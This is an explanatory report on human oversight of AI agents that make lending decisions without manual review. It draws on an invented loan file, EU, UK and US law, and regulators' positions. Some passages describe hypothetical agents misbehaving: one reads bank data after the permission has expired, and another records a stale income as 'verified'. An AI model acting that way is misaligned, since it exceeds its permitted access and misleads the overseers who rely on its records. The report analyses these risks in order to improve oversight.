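# Human oversight of automated decisions when AI agents act without manual review

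## What human review did, and what changes when an AI agent acts

An automated decision is one that software produces about a person or a transaction, whether or not a person confirms it. Lenders use automated decisions to grant or refuse credit, insurers to price policies, and other businesses to pay invoices. In many of these systems, the decision first went through manual review, in which an employee examined the individual case before the decision took effect. The employee's formal job was usually to confirm that the case met the rules, but while reading the papers, the employee sometimes found that an income figure was out of date, a debt was listed twice, or the customer had never agreed to something.

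AI agents now do more of this work from end to end. An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as fetching records, writing to databases and sending payments. *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026), an article from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that humans made the loan decision for most of the history of consumer credit, but that agents are moving deeper into the mortgage process and already handle routine servicing. The UK government expects agents to find products, compare options, start purchases and complete the payments. If nobody opens the file, the errors an employee used to notice will go through unless something else finds them.

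### A loan file with three faults

In this invented example, a woman applies for a home loan with a monthly payment of $1,200. The lender requires her total monthly debt payments, including the new loan, to be at most 40 percent of her monthly income. Her file contains an income record of $5,200 a month, a credit report showing two car loans at $380 a month each, and a connection that lets the lender fetch transactions from her bank account. The payments add up to $1,960, which is 37.7 percent of her income, so the file passes.

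It should not have, because the income record is fourteen months old, and the applicant has since cut her hours by a quarter and now earns $3,900. The two car loans are one loan listed twice, and the permission she gave to fetch bank data has expired.

| What the lender corrects | Monthly income | Monthly debt payments | Ratio | Result at a 40 percent limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5,200 | $1,960 | 37.7% | Passes |
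| The double debt only | $5,200 | $1,580 | 30.4% | Passes easily |
| The old income only | $3,900 | $1,960 | 50.3% | Fails by a wide margin |
| Both | $3,900 | $1,580 | 40.5% | Fails by $20 a month |

The old income and the double-counted debt push the ratio in opposite directions, so the uncorrected ratio looks ordinary. A reviewer who noticed only the old income would turn down a borrower who only needs a slightly smaller loan, while one who noticed only the double-counted debt would approve the loan with more confidence than before. The expired permission doesn't affect the ratio, so a reviewer can't detect it from the result.

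All three are record faults, or errors in the data a decision rests on. A logic error is a wrong decision reached from correct data, because the rule or model is wrong for the case. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI models on questions from mortgage lending, describes a model that accepted a set of rent payments as valid even though they added up to more than the total in the applicant's profile. The documents contained both figures, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from them. A reviewer can find a logic error like this by checking the file against the rule. To find a record fault, the reviewer needs something more, perhaps a date, a second record or a phone call.

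### How the faults get in, and what exposes them

A stale record is one that was once true and no longer is. The loan file contained one because the applicant had made an enquiry with the same lender fourteen months earlier, and the application form was filled in automatically from the customer database. Such a database may well store the date the entry was last saved rather than the date on the pay slip behind it. A loan clerk who opens the scanned pay slip sees its date at the top.

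Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from US lenders, sets explicit age limits on the documents used for the loans it accepts. Its *Allowable Age of Credit Documents and Federal Income Tax Returns* (2025) requires income documents and credit reports to be no more than four months old on the date of the loan note, the borrower's signed promise to repay. The lender must update anything older. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* also requires the latest pay slip to be dated no earlier than 30 days before the application. The fourteen-month-old record is too old under both rules.

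A document's age doesn't always show whether it is stale, though. Tax returns follow the filing calendar, so in Fannie Mae's example the 2021 return still counted as the "most recent year's" on 15 February 2023, more than thirteen months after that tax year ended. But a pay slip from three weeks ago is stale if the applicant lost her job on Monday. An experienced clerk knows this and asks her whether anything has changed.

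A duplicate is one person, debt or invoice that a system records more than once, or two people whom it merges into one record. Here the original car lender sold the loan. The buyer reported it under its own name and account number, the seller never closed its entry, and software that matches accounts by name and number counted two debts. *What are common credit report errors that I should look for*, a guide for borrowers from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lists "same debt listed more than once, possibly with different names". It also describes the opposite fault, the mixed file, in which accounts of another person with a similar name end up in the borrower's report. Another CFPB list includes wrong information that comes back after someone has corrected it, so a duplicate that a clerk removed last year may be in the file again. The car loan is recognizable as a duplicate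 because both entries have the same opening date, original amount and $380 payment, and the applicant owns only one car.

The expired permission is a case of missing consent, in which the permission needed to use data or take an action was never given, has expired or was withdrawn. UK rules show how a permission can lapse without anyone noticing. Customers who let an outside firm read their bank account once had to prove their identity to the bank again every 90 days. *Changes to the SCA-RTS and to the guidance* (2021), a policy statement from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), removed that step, partly because it drove customers away. One trade association found that between 35 and 87 percent of them stopped using the services as a result. The outside firm must now reconfirm the customer's consent every 90 days instead, a requirement the FCA intended to keep people from sharing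 data unwittingly. But the firm that wants the data must now keep track of the 90 days, and because the bank no longer interrupts the connection, it can keep working after the permission has expired. An industry comment in Credit Connect's *FCA outlines new open finance measures*, on the regulator's 2026 plans, calls for a review of the 90-day interval because it causes friction. In the United States, the text of a CFPB rule sets a longer limit of one year from the consumer's latest authorization.

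A clerk would find the expired permission by reading the date on the consent form, provided the form is in the file. Of the three faults, the clerk is probably least likely to catch this one, since nothing else about the case looks odd. The expired permission also makes the stale income record harder to detect, because the best evidence that it is stale is the monthly deposit of $3,900 in the applicant's bank account, which the lender is no longer allowed to look up.

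### The same file under four arrangements

**A person decides.** The clerk opens the pay slip to copy the income into a form, and reads the credit report to add up the debts. The work is slow. Toles and colleagues describe how the underwriter, the employee who judges the application, has to reconcile the borrower's own account of her finances with bank statements that follow no standard format. Because the clerk has to handle every document that matters, she may catch faults along the way, though a tired clerk could miss the date. If she phones the applicant, gets a new pay slip and carries on, the finished file looks like any other, so it is hard to say afterwards how many faults this kind of review removed.

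**Software recommends and a person decides.** Here the loan officer starts from a result. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), AI tools now score business borrowers and draft loan memos before bankers see the request, often at banks that have not updated their own rules. For the invented file, the officer reads a memo with a ratio of 37.7 percent and a recommendation to approve, with the pay slip attached. The officer can still override the software, or depart from its recommendation, but first needs a reason to open the attachment.

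Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes that less likely. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, considers a process to be in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the software as though it were operating on its own.

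**Software decides and a person handles exceptions.** Most cases never reach a person. The rest are escalated, meaning the system passes them to a person because a rule requires it or because the system's confidence is low. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) describes such a design for business insurance, where fully automated decisions remain rare. In this design, the AI handles routine cases and sends uncertain cases and policy exceptions to an underwriter, who can override any decision.

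The problem in the loan file is easy to miss because the file looks routine. Every field has a value and the ratio is under the limit. The EDPS says it is a mistake to assume that systems will refer unusual cases to a person, since many have no mechanism for doing so and may not stop when uncertain. It suggests, for example, that a welfare system should alert a person when income records conflict with declared income. That is sound advice, but it would not help here if the income figures on the application form and in the database both came from the same old pay slip, because they would match.

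**An agent carries out the whole task.** The lender tells the agent only to process the application. The agent takes the income from the customer database, orders the credit report, opens the bank connection (which still works), computes 37.7 percent, approves the loan, enters the income as verified and sends the offer. Another agent, or the same one with better instructions, might stop at the date on the pay slip and ask the applicant for a new pay slip. Either way, no step requires a person to read the file.

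### What is different about an agent

In the other arrangements, a person or a fixed program assembled the file, which then stayed unchanged while a person or a rule judged it. An agent assembles the file as it goes. Crosman (2026), in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, reports on a bank's agent that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. This is useful, and it gives the agent choices that staff used to make. Suppose the agent in the example does notice that the income record is old. A sensible next step would be to look at recent deposits in the applicant's bank account, but the agent would then be fixing the stale record by using data without permission.

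The number of steps also matters, because each step takes the previous result as given. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe the process as a loop that runs from data to model to agent to action and back to new data. A failure at one point can spread through the loop's connections, which they call a cross-layer cascade. They also insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate. In an office, these steps often happened on different days and involved different people, so someone might catch an error that a colleague had missed. An agent can complete all four in one run, including sending a payment.

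Probably the least obvious change comes when the agent writes its results back into the records. Once it has entered "income verified, $5,200" under today's date, the figure from the fourteen-month-old pay slip looks current. The next program that applies a four-month age limit will accept the entry, and so will a person who checks only the database. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), on how payment firms assess the merchants they take on, states that an explanation generated by AI "is not new source evidence", a principle that fits this case. It recommends keeping the source's original response and the original decision, and adding any correction beside them with the reason for it.

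But an agent can make the comparisons that clerks skip because they run out of time. In the test cases that Toles and colleagues built, the applicant's profile alone has 162 fields and the average bank statement has about 34 transactions. For every applicant, software can compare all the accounts on a credit report by opening date, amount and payment, and so find the double car loan in files where a clerk would have glanced at the total. Agents can also save time. First Internet Bank of Indiana used them to cut its compliance review of certain small-business loans from between eight and ten hours to under one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many problems the faster review misses.

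Whether an agent can find a fault also depends on whether the documents show signs of it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food benefits, assumes that AI can flag data-entry errors but not income from a job the applicant never disclosed, because nothing in the case documents would point to it. These are assumptions, but they seem reasonable, and they fit the loan file fairly well. The old date and the double debt both appear in the documents, but the applicant's shorter hours would come to light only if someone asked her or looked at her bank account with permission. An agent can also ask her, if its designers have told it to.

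### Oversight before, during and after the action

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when there is reason to, with the aim of reducing risk. The paper holds that oversight does not arise incidentally and that an organisation has to assign it to someone. Much of what the loan clerk caught was incidental in this sense, so a lender that removes the clerk may lose a safeguard that was never part of the clerk's job description.

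Oversight is meaningful, rather than a formal sign-off, when human involvement can change the outcome and improves decisions. The EDPS similarly distinguishes active involvement from a symbolic gesture, while the law has its own tests. Gaube and colleagues separate handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, in which a person has to recognise that an output is wrong. The loan file needs error detection because the system has not failed in a way it could report.

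When every action requires approval, the agent pauses before each one and asks a person for permission. What the person can catch depends largely on when the agent pauses and what it shows them. If the agent asks to send the offer and shows the ratio, the approver is in the same position as the loan officer with the memo. If it asks to open the bank connection and shows the date of the applicant's consent, the approver would see, before anyone used the data, that the permission had expired.

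Monitoring during operation means a person watches the agent at work and can halt it. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, since the person can still step in before an output takes effect, but only with enough time and a usable way to intervene. An agent that finishes a loan in minutes leaves little time. Someone watching a hundred such agents will also tend to see totals, such as a jump in approvals, in which the invented file would not stand out.

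Review after the fact checks an audit sample, a set of completed decisions. It comes too late for this applicant, who already has a loan that she may struggle to repay, but it can help prevent later errors. Gaube and colleagues describe a systemic layer of oversight that uses data from days or weeks to change the system itself. The lender can also place seeded faults, which are known errors, among the real cases to measure its reviewers' catch rate, the share of the faulty cases put before them that they identify. All of this requires the auditor to open the original pay slip, because the agent's entry shows only an income of $5,200, marked as verified, with a recent date.

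## What the law counts as meaningful human review

Before the lender in the invented example lets an agent approve loan applications that nobody reads, it has to establish whether the law requires a person to take part in the decision, and what that person must do for their involvement to count. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the applicant's rights depend on the answer. It matters much less in the United States, where federal credit law regulates the reasons a lender gives and the records it relies on, however it reaches the decision.

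### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

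Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a clerk pressing "confirm" were enough to take a decision outside the article, any lender could easily avoid it. Europe's data protection authorities said in joint guidelines from 2018 that token involvement doesn't count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. On that reading, a loan officer who sees a memo with a ratio of 37.7 percent and never opens the pay slip has probably not done enough.

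The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after the German credit information agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA calculates scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay, and supplies them to lenders. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

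In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. To assess the effect on the applicant, it relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. So if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, Article 22 already applies to the agency that produced it, even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

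The judges wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand the logic of the score from the agency, because the agency would not have made a decision. The bank generally doesn't have that information, so it could not explain the score either. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which means a firm can breach it even if nobody complains. It held that a national law authorising decisions Article 22 would otherwise prohibit must require firms to minimise the risk of errors, correct inaccuracies and let people reach a human.

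The court inferred the score's influence from how often refusals followed low scores, and did not examine what bank staff did with the files. A lender could run the same comparison on its own decisions. The result would need careful interpretation, though, because officers who check every file thoroughly would also agree with an accurate score most of the time.

It is less clear how far the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment extends to agents. Suppose one company's agent gathers documents and reports "income verified, $5,200", and a second company's software approves the loan largely because of that entry. The entry determines the outcome as much as a SCHUFA score does, but it states a fact, while the judgment concerned a prediction about a person. A court would have to decide whether that difference matters.

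A later CJEU ruling addressed the secrecy that OQ had faced. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. It suggested the company might explain how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation could reveal an error in a person's record, since someone who learns that a lower debt total would have changed the result has a reason to check the total.

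In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a firm could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 22 contains little about how the human reviewer should work. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, gives more detail. It classifies certain AI systems as high-risk, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 of the Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires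 a design that helps them stay aware of automation bias.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work.

But neither article requires anyone to read each file. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A lender could argue that one trained employee who watches many agents and can stop any of them is sufficient, but it is unclear whether a regulator would accept that for home loans.

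Some agents may fall outside the rules. The entry on creditworthiness covers assessments of natural persons, so it doesn't extend to an agent that assesses a company for a loan or one that pays invoices. Article 6 also exempts systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. A lender might describe an agent that only collects pay slips and bank data as preparatory, even though the old income figure enters the file at that stage. If the agent then assesses the applicant's finances, it is almost certainly profiling her.

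Credit-scoring systems don't have to meet these requirements yet. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). It was signed on 8 July, published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services such as credit, is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Systems already on the market before the rules apply generally don't have to comply until their design changes significantly.

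### A right to a person in consumer credit

Since 20 November 2026, EU member states have had to apply the revised Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225. Borrowers rely on the national law that implements it, so the details vary by country. If a lender assesses creditworthiness using automated processing of personal data, Article 18 gives the consumer the right to request and obtain human intervention from the lender. The consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, express a point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. A lender that used automated processing must tell consumers whose applications it rejects about their right to human intervention.

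The directive's trigger is much wider than that of Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 doesn't apply if an employee really considers the decision, so a lender may be tempted to overstate the employee's involvement. Under the directive, automated processing only has to be part of the assessment. A borrower whose file also went through a loan officer therefore has the same right as one whose file went only through an AI agent, and nobody has to work out how carefully the officer read it.

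Article 18 also requires the lender to use relevant and accurate information about income and expenses and to verify it appropriately, where necessary against documents it can check independently. The lender may grant the credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations. A lender that took a fourteen-month-old income figure from its own database would have trouble showing that it had met these duties.

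However, the directive excludes loans secured on a home, and generally those above €100,000, so the woman in the example could not use it. The older Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014 requires a lender that refuses a home loan to tell the applicant if the decision was based on automated processing, but it gives no comparable right to a human review. Even where the newer right exists, the applicant has to invoke it. The agent approved the woman's application, so she has no obvious reason to ask for a review, although one would have shown that she can't afford the loan.

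### The UK test and the employers who did not meet it

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act also relaxed the rules so that firms may generally make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22C, the safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

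The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applies the test in a report on recruitment software. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the critical question is whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it is applied, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. A person who applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate is not meaningfully involved. People who help design or configure a scoring model don't count either, because they do their work before there is a candidate whose outcome they could change.

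Most of the employers the ICO dealt with believed they met this standard. Their recruitment tools scored each candidate's suitability, and hiring managers had to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand who went through to the next stage. The employers regarded this as decision support, but the evidence the ICO saw indicated that, in practice, they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-ranked candidates, and employers could not consistently show how they guarded against this.

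One of the ICO's case studies describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject the candidates. A green candidate in the same recruitment round may have had a full human assessment, so an employer can't establish meaningful involvement once for the whole process. Each decision about each candidate must involve meaningful human review, or the employer must provide the safeguards for automated decisions.

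The regulator based this finding on its dealings with employers, not on a measured sample of decisions, so it doesn't show what share of rejections no person considered. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-check company, in which 37 percent of 1,000 HR and talent professionals reported automating rejections entirely. That figure relies on respondents' accounts of their own practice.

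In recruitment, the neglected cases were mostly rejections. The loan file suggests that a lender could have the opposite problem, with officers who study the refusals but approve without checking anything the software recommends approving. Under the ICO's test, those approvals would be treated the same way as the neglected rejections if they have significant effects, as a mortgage approval surely does.

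A reviewer who has authority, opens the file and thinks about the ratio passes this test for meaningful involvement, even if they overlook the date on the pay slip and so miss the fault. In a paper that disclaims any legal interpretation, the EDPS uses the separate term "effective" for oversight that tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. It also warns that operators with formal authority may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to be right. A job description that grants the power to override is therefore fairly weak evidence that anyone uses that power.

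### The United States: reasons, records and a few state rights

US federal law gives loan applicants no general right to have a person review the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require the lender to notify the applicant of its decision, generally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. An applicant who is refused is entitled to the specific principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. The lender's duties are the same whether a clerk, a scoring model or an agent made the decision.

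The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties about the data. A credit reporting agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of its reports. If a lender refuses credit because of a report, the lender must identify the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant about her right to get a free copy and dispute errors. If she disputes an item, the agency usually has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify.

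Together, these laws let the applicant act as a reviewer. Suppose the lender in the example had noticed the old income but not the duplicate car loan. It would have calculated a ratio of 50.3 percent and refused. The notice might give the reason as excessive obligations in relation to income. The woman could then order her credit report, see the same car loan listed twice and dispute one entry. She is well placed to find this error because she knows she owns one car. After the correction, she would miss the limit by only $20 a month.

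But she receives a statement of reasons only if the lender refuses her or takes some other adverse action. In the version where both faults go unnoticed, the lender approves the loan, so it owes her no statement, and the duplicate stays on her credit report.

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology used for significant decisions in financial and lending services, housing, employment and other fields. Businesses already using the technology for such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. A business must let consumers opt out of the technology, but in many cases it can instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. To count as human involvement under the rules, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

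This resembles the UK test, but it will help few loan applicants because the underlying California privacy statute exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers, along with much of the activity that the FCRA regulates. Most of a consumer's loan file falls under one of these exemptions.

Minnesota's consumer privacy law, in force since July 2025, comes closest to dealing directly with faulty records. A person subject to certain profiling decisions can question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data behind it. If the data were inaccurate, the person can have them corrected and the decision reevaluated. The statute doesn't require a human to reevaluate the decision, and it too has broad exemptions for banks and financial data.

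Colorado's legislature passed a fuller right in 2024. Its AI act entitled people who received an adverse decision on matters such as lending to a statement of reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026. Because lawmakers have reopened the act once, its 2024 wording shows what such a right can look like but is a less reliable guide to a Colorado lender's current duties.

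### Which rules reach which fault

The provisions that grant a right to a human reviewer mostly do not specify what the reviewer should look for. Other provisions set the duties relevant to stale records, duplicates and missing consent, and these duties apply even if no person takes part.

| Fault in the loan file | EU and UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Income record fourteen months old | GDPR: data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date | Ability-to-repay rule: a home lender must verify current or reasonably expected income |
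| One car loan listed twice, or another person's debt in the file | GDPR: accuracy duty on both agency and lender, and a right to correction | FCRA: accuracy duty on the agency, which must investigate disputes |
| Expired permission to read the bank account | Payments law: explicit consent for account access. GDPR: a lawful basis for each use | FCRA: permissible purpose for the credit report. Bank access depends on the customer's authorization |

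None of the general rules on stale records sets an age limit for a pay slip. The GDPR's standard, "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", depends on the purpose, so an old income figure may be harmless in an archive but unlawful as the basis for a loan. The FCRA's age limits protect people from old negative information, requiring most negative entries to leave a credit report after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. For home loans, the US ability-to-repay rule is more useful because it requires the lender to consider current or reasonably expected income and verify it from reasonably reliable third-party records. A fourteen-month-old pay slip comes from a third party, but it is poor evidence of what the applicant earns today. Fannie Mae sets a four-month limit as a condition of buying the loan, and a fixed limit is far easier to program into an agent than a reasonableness standard.

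European and US law differ on who must check for duplicates and mistaken identity. In Europe, the lender is responsible for the accuracy of the personal data it uses, including data it bought, and must be able to demonstrate compliance. The CJEU repeated in the SCHUFA case that all processing must satisfy these principles, so a lawful ground for automating the decision doesn't excuse bad data. In the United States, the FCRA places the main accuracy duty on the credit reporting agency, and companies that supply it with data must investigate disputes. A lender that only reads the report has no comparable duty to notice that two car loans have the same opening date and payment. To keep errors from returning, the act allows an agency to restore a deleted entry only if the company that supplied it certifies that it is accurate and complete. The agency must then notify the consumer within five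 business days.

The third fault is harder to classify because "consent" can refer to different permissions. Under the GDPR, consent is one of several lawful grounds for using personal data. A lender processing an application can often rely instead on the applicant's request to take steps towards a contract. But this ground doesn't replace the explicit consent that European payments law requires before an outside firm may read someone's bank account. The agent in the example might therefore have a lawful ground for assessing the woman's income but no right to open the connection.

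In the United States, a lender normally needs no separate consent to order a credit report on a loan applicant, because the application gives the lender a permissible purpose. The expired permission concerns only the bank data. The CFPB rule would limit such permissions to a year, but a federal court halted its enforcement in October 2025 while the agency reconsidered it.

A careful reviewer could look for all of this, but a lender could also meet most of these duties with software that checks dates, compares accounts and refuses to open a connection after the permission expires. The law generally treats both methods the same.

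### What financial supervisors say about agents

Financial supervisors focus on the bank and ask who is responsible when an agent goes wrong. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, has published a discussion paper on agents. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who responded to the paper in November 2026, notes in Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable* that it contains preliminary views and creates no new obligations. The HKMA's proposals include disclosure to customers, human assistance and review, meaningful human oversight and traceable actions. Thornhill also wants banks to tell customers the reason for a refusal, because customers should not have to diagnose an agent's hidden error first.

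Hong Kong's banks were already testing agents when the paper came out. 戴 and 张 (2026) report in *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI* that more than 60 percent of the use cases in the second round of the HKMA's trial programme for generative AI explored agents. Their report covers the HKMA's ART framework (accountability, resilience and trust), announced on 15 October 2026. The HKMA's deputy chief executive, Arthur Yuen, called for clear responsibility and effective human oversight as banks move from systems that generate text to systems that act.

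How much human involvement the HKMA expects depends on the use. For generative AI in its early stages, the regulator expected banks to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the system's decisions. NoCash, a payments news site, quotes the HKMA's Darryl Chan as saying that customers should also be able to opt out and request human intervention. In a speech republished by the Bank for International Settlements, the HKMA describes a human in the loop as a necessary safeguard "depending on the risks associated with a use case". The HKMA is less flexible about responsibility. The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026) reports that Raymond Chan, who heads enforcement at the HKMA, said the regulator would never accept a bank blaming the machine for a failure of internal controls.

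Hong Kong's securities regulator is preparing guidance on agentic AI that will set out principles while preserving human accountability and oversight throughout the workflow, according to Srinivasan (2026) in *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*.

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) covers AI in draft guidance on models of every kind, such as those that approve loans or flag fraud. It released the draft on 24 June 2026 and took comments for a month, according to DSCI's *Brief RBI's draft guidance regulatory principles model risk management 2026* (2026), which also lists human oversight and disclosure to customers among the requirements. Boards would have to approve a risk management framework. The Star's *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks* (2026) reports that all models, including those banks buy from outside, would need independent validation.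 The RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) allows for further requirements for AI models.

The draft's most concrete requirement, as quoted by ThePrint, is for "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements". A kill switch is useful once someone knows that a system is failing. It would not have helped with the invented loan file, because the approval looked ordinary. The model validation that the draft requires could also miss the fault if the validators test the model on clean data.

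In April 2026, three US federal bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve, revised their guidance on model risk and excluded generative and agentic AI because they considered it novel and rapidly evolving, according to quintona's *Agent Risk Management*. The guidance therefore doesn't yet cover how banks should control AI agents, but the laws on credit decisions and credit reports still apply to a bank that uses one.

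Officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, have gone further and questioned the use of a human in the loop as a governance tool. They suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). The UK already has a structure for this in its senior managers regime, which makes named executives answerable for particular areas of a financial firm and lets regulators take action against them personally.

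There is a good case for this view. A person who approves hundreds of agent actions a day may defer to the system, and the firm can then blame that person for any errors they miss. An executive who answers for the results has more reason to find out which controls work, such as a reviewer, an automatic date check or a smaller role for the agent. The executive can also change the customer database that supplied the old income figure, which a loan officer usually can't.

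The weakness is that accountability depends on someone discovering the error, and the three faults differ in how likely that is. If the woman can't keep up her payments, the lender loses money and will probably investigate. A lender that wrongly refuses a sound borrower may never find out, and one that reads a bank account after the permission has expired faces no consequences unless a customer or regulator notices. For those errors, an executive's responsibility means little unless the firm also looks for them.

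## Theory of how many errors a reviewer can catch

How many record faults a lender finds depends on how many files its staff open and how often they notice a fault in an open file. Four quantities give a first estimate. N is the number of decisions in a period, and p is the fault rate, the share of those decisions that rest on a faulty record. The share of decisions that a person reviews is r, and d is the catch rate. If the lender picks files for review at random and staff correct every fault they identify, the number of faults that pass is:

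N × p × (1 − r × d)

N × p is the number of faulty decisions, and r × d is the chance that a reviewer opens a given faulty file and notices the fault.

### A day at an invented lender

In this invented example, a lender handles 1,000 files a day, 2 percent of them faulty. Staff review every file and catch 70 percent of the faulty ones, so 6 of the 20 pass. The lender then brings in an agent that handles 10,000 files a day, but staff still review only 1,000, chosen at random. In a third version, software chooses the 1,000 files by flagging suspicious ones, and they include 80 percent of all the faulty files.

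| Arrangement | Files a day | Faulty files | Faulty files that staff review | Faults caught | Faults that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review every file | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Agent, random review of 1,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 20 | 14 | 186 |
| Agent, flags choose the 1,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 160 | 112 | 88 |

Staff catch 14 faults a day both before the agent is introduced and afterwards under random review. A manager who counts corrections would see no change, although the number of faults staff miss has risen from 6 to 186. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on review capacity, argues more generally that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors increase with volume.

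Some of the increase comes from handling ten times as many files, but the share of all files that pass with a fault also rises, from 0.6 to 1.86 percent. The agent would match the old share if 0.65 percent of its files were faulty, about a third of the original rate. To keep the number of undetected faults at six a day, it would need a fault rate of about 0.065 percent. Naito thinks the absolute number is what matters when errors can do severe or irreversible harm. For ordinary loans, the share seems a fairer measure, since the extra files also include thousands of sound decisions.

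Improving reviewers' catch rate also helps more when work is flagged for review than when it is chosen at random. If training raised the catch rate from 70 to 90 percent, the number of faults that pass would fall from 186 to 182 under random review, but from 88 to 56 with flags. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of the first system's work and 29.6 percent of the second's. Presumably the second was better at indicating which of its answers were doubtful.

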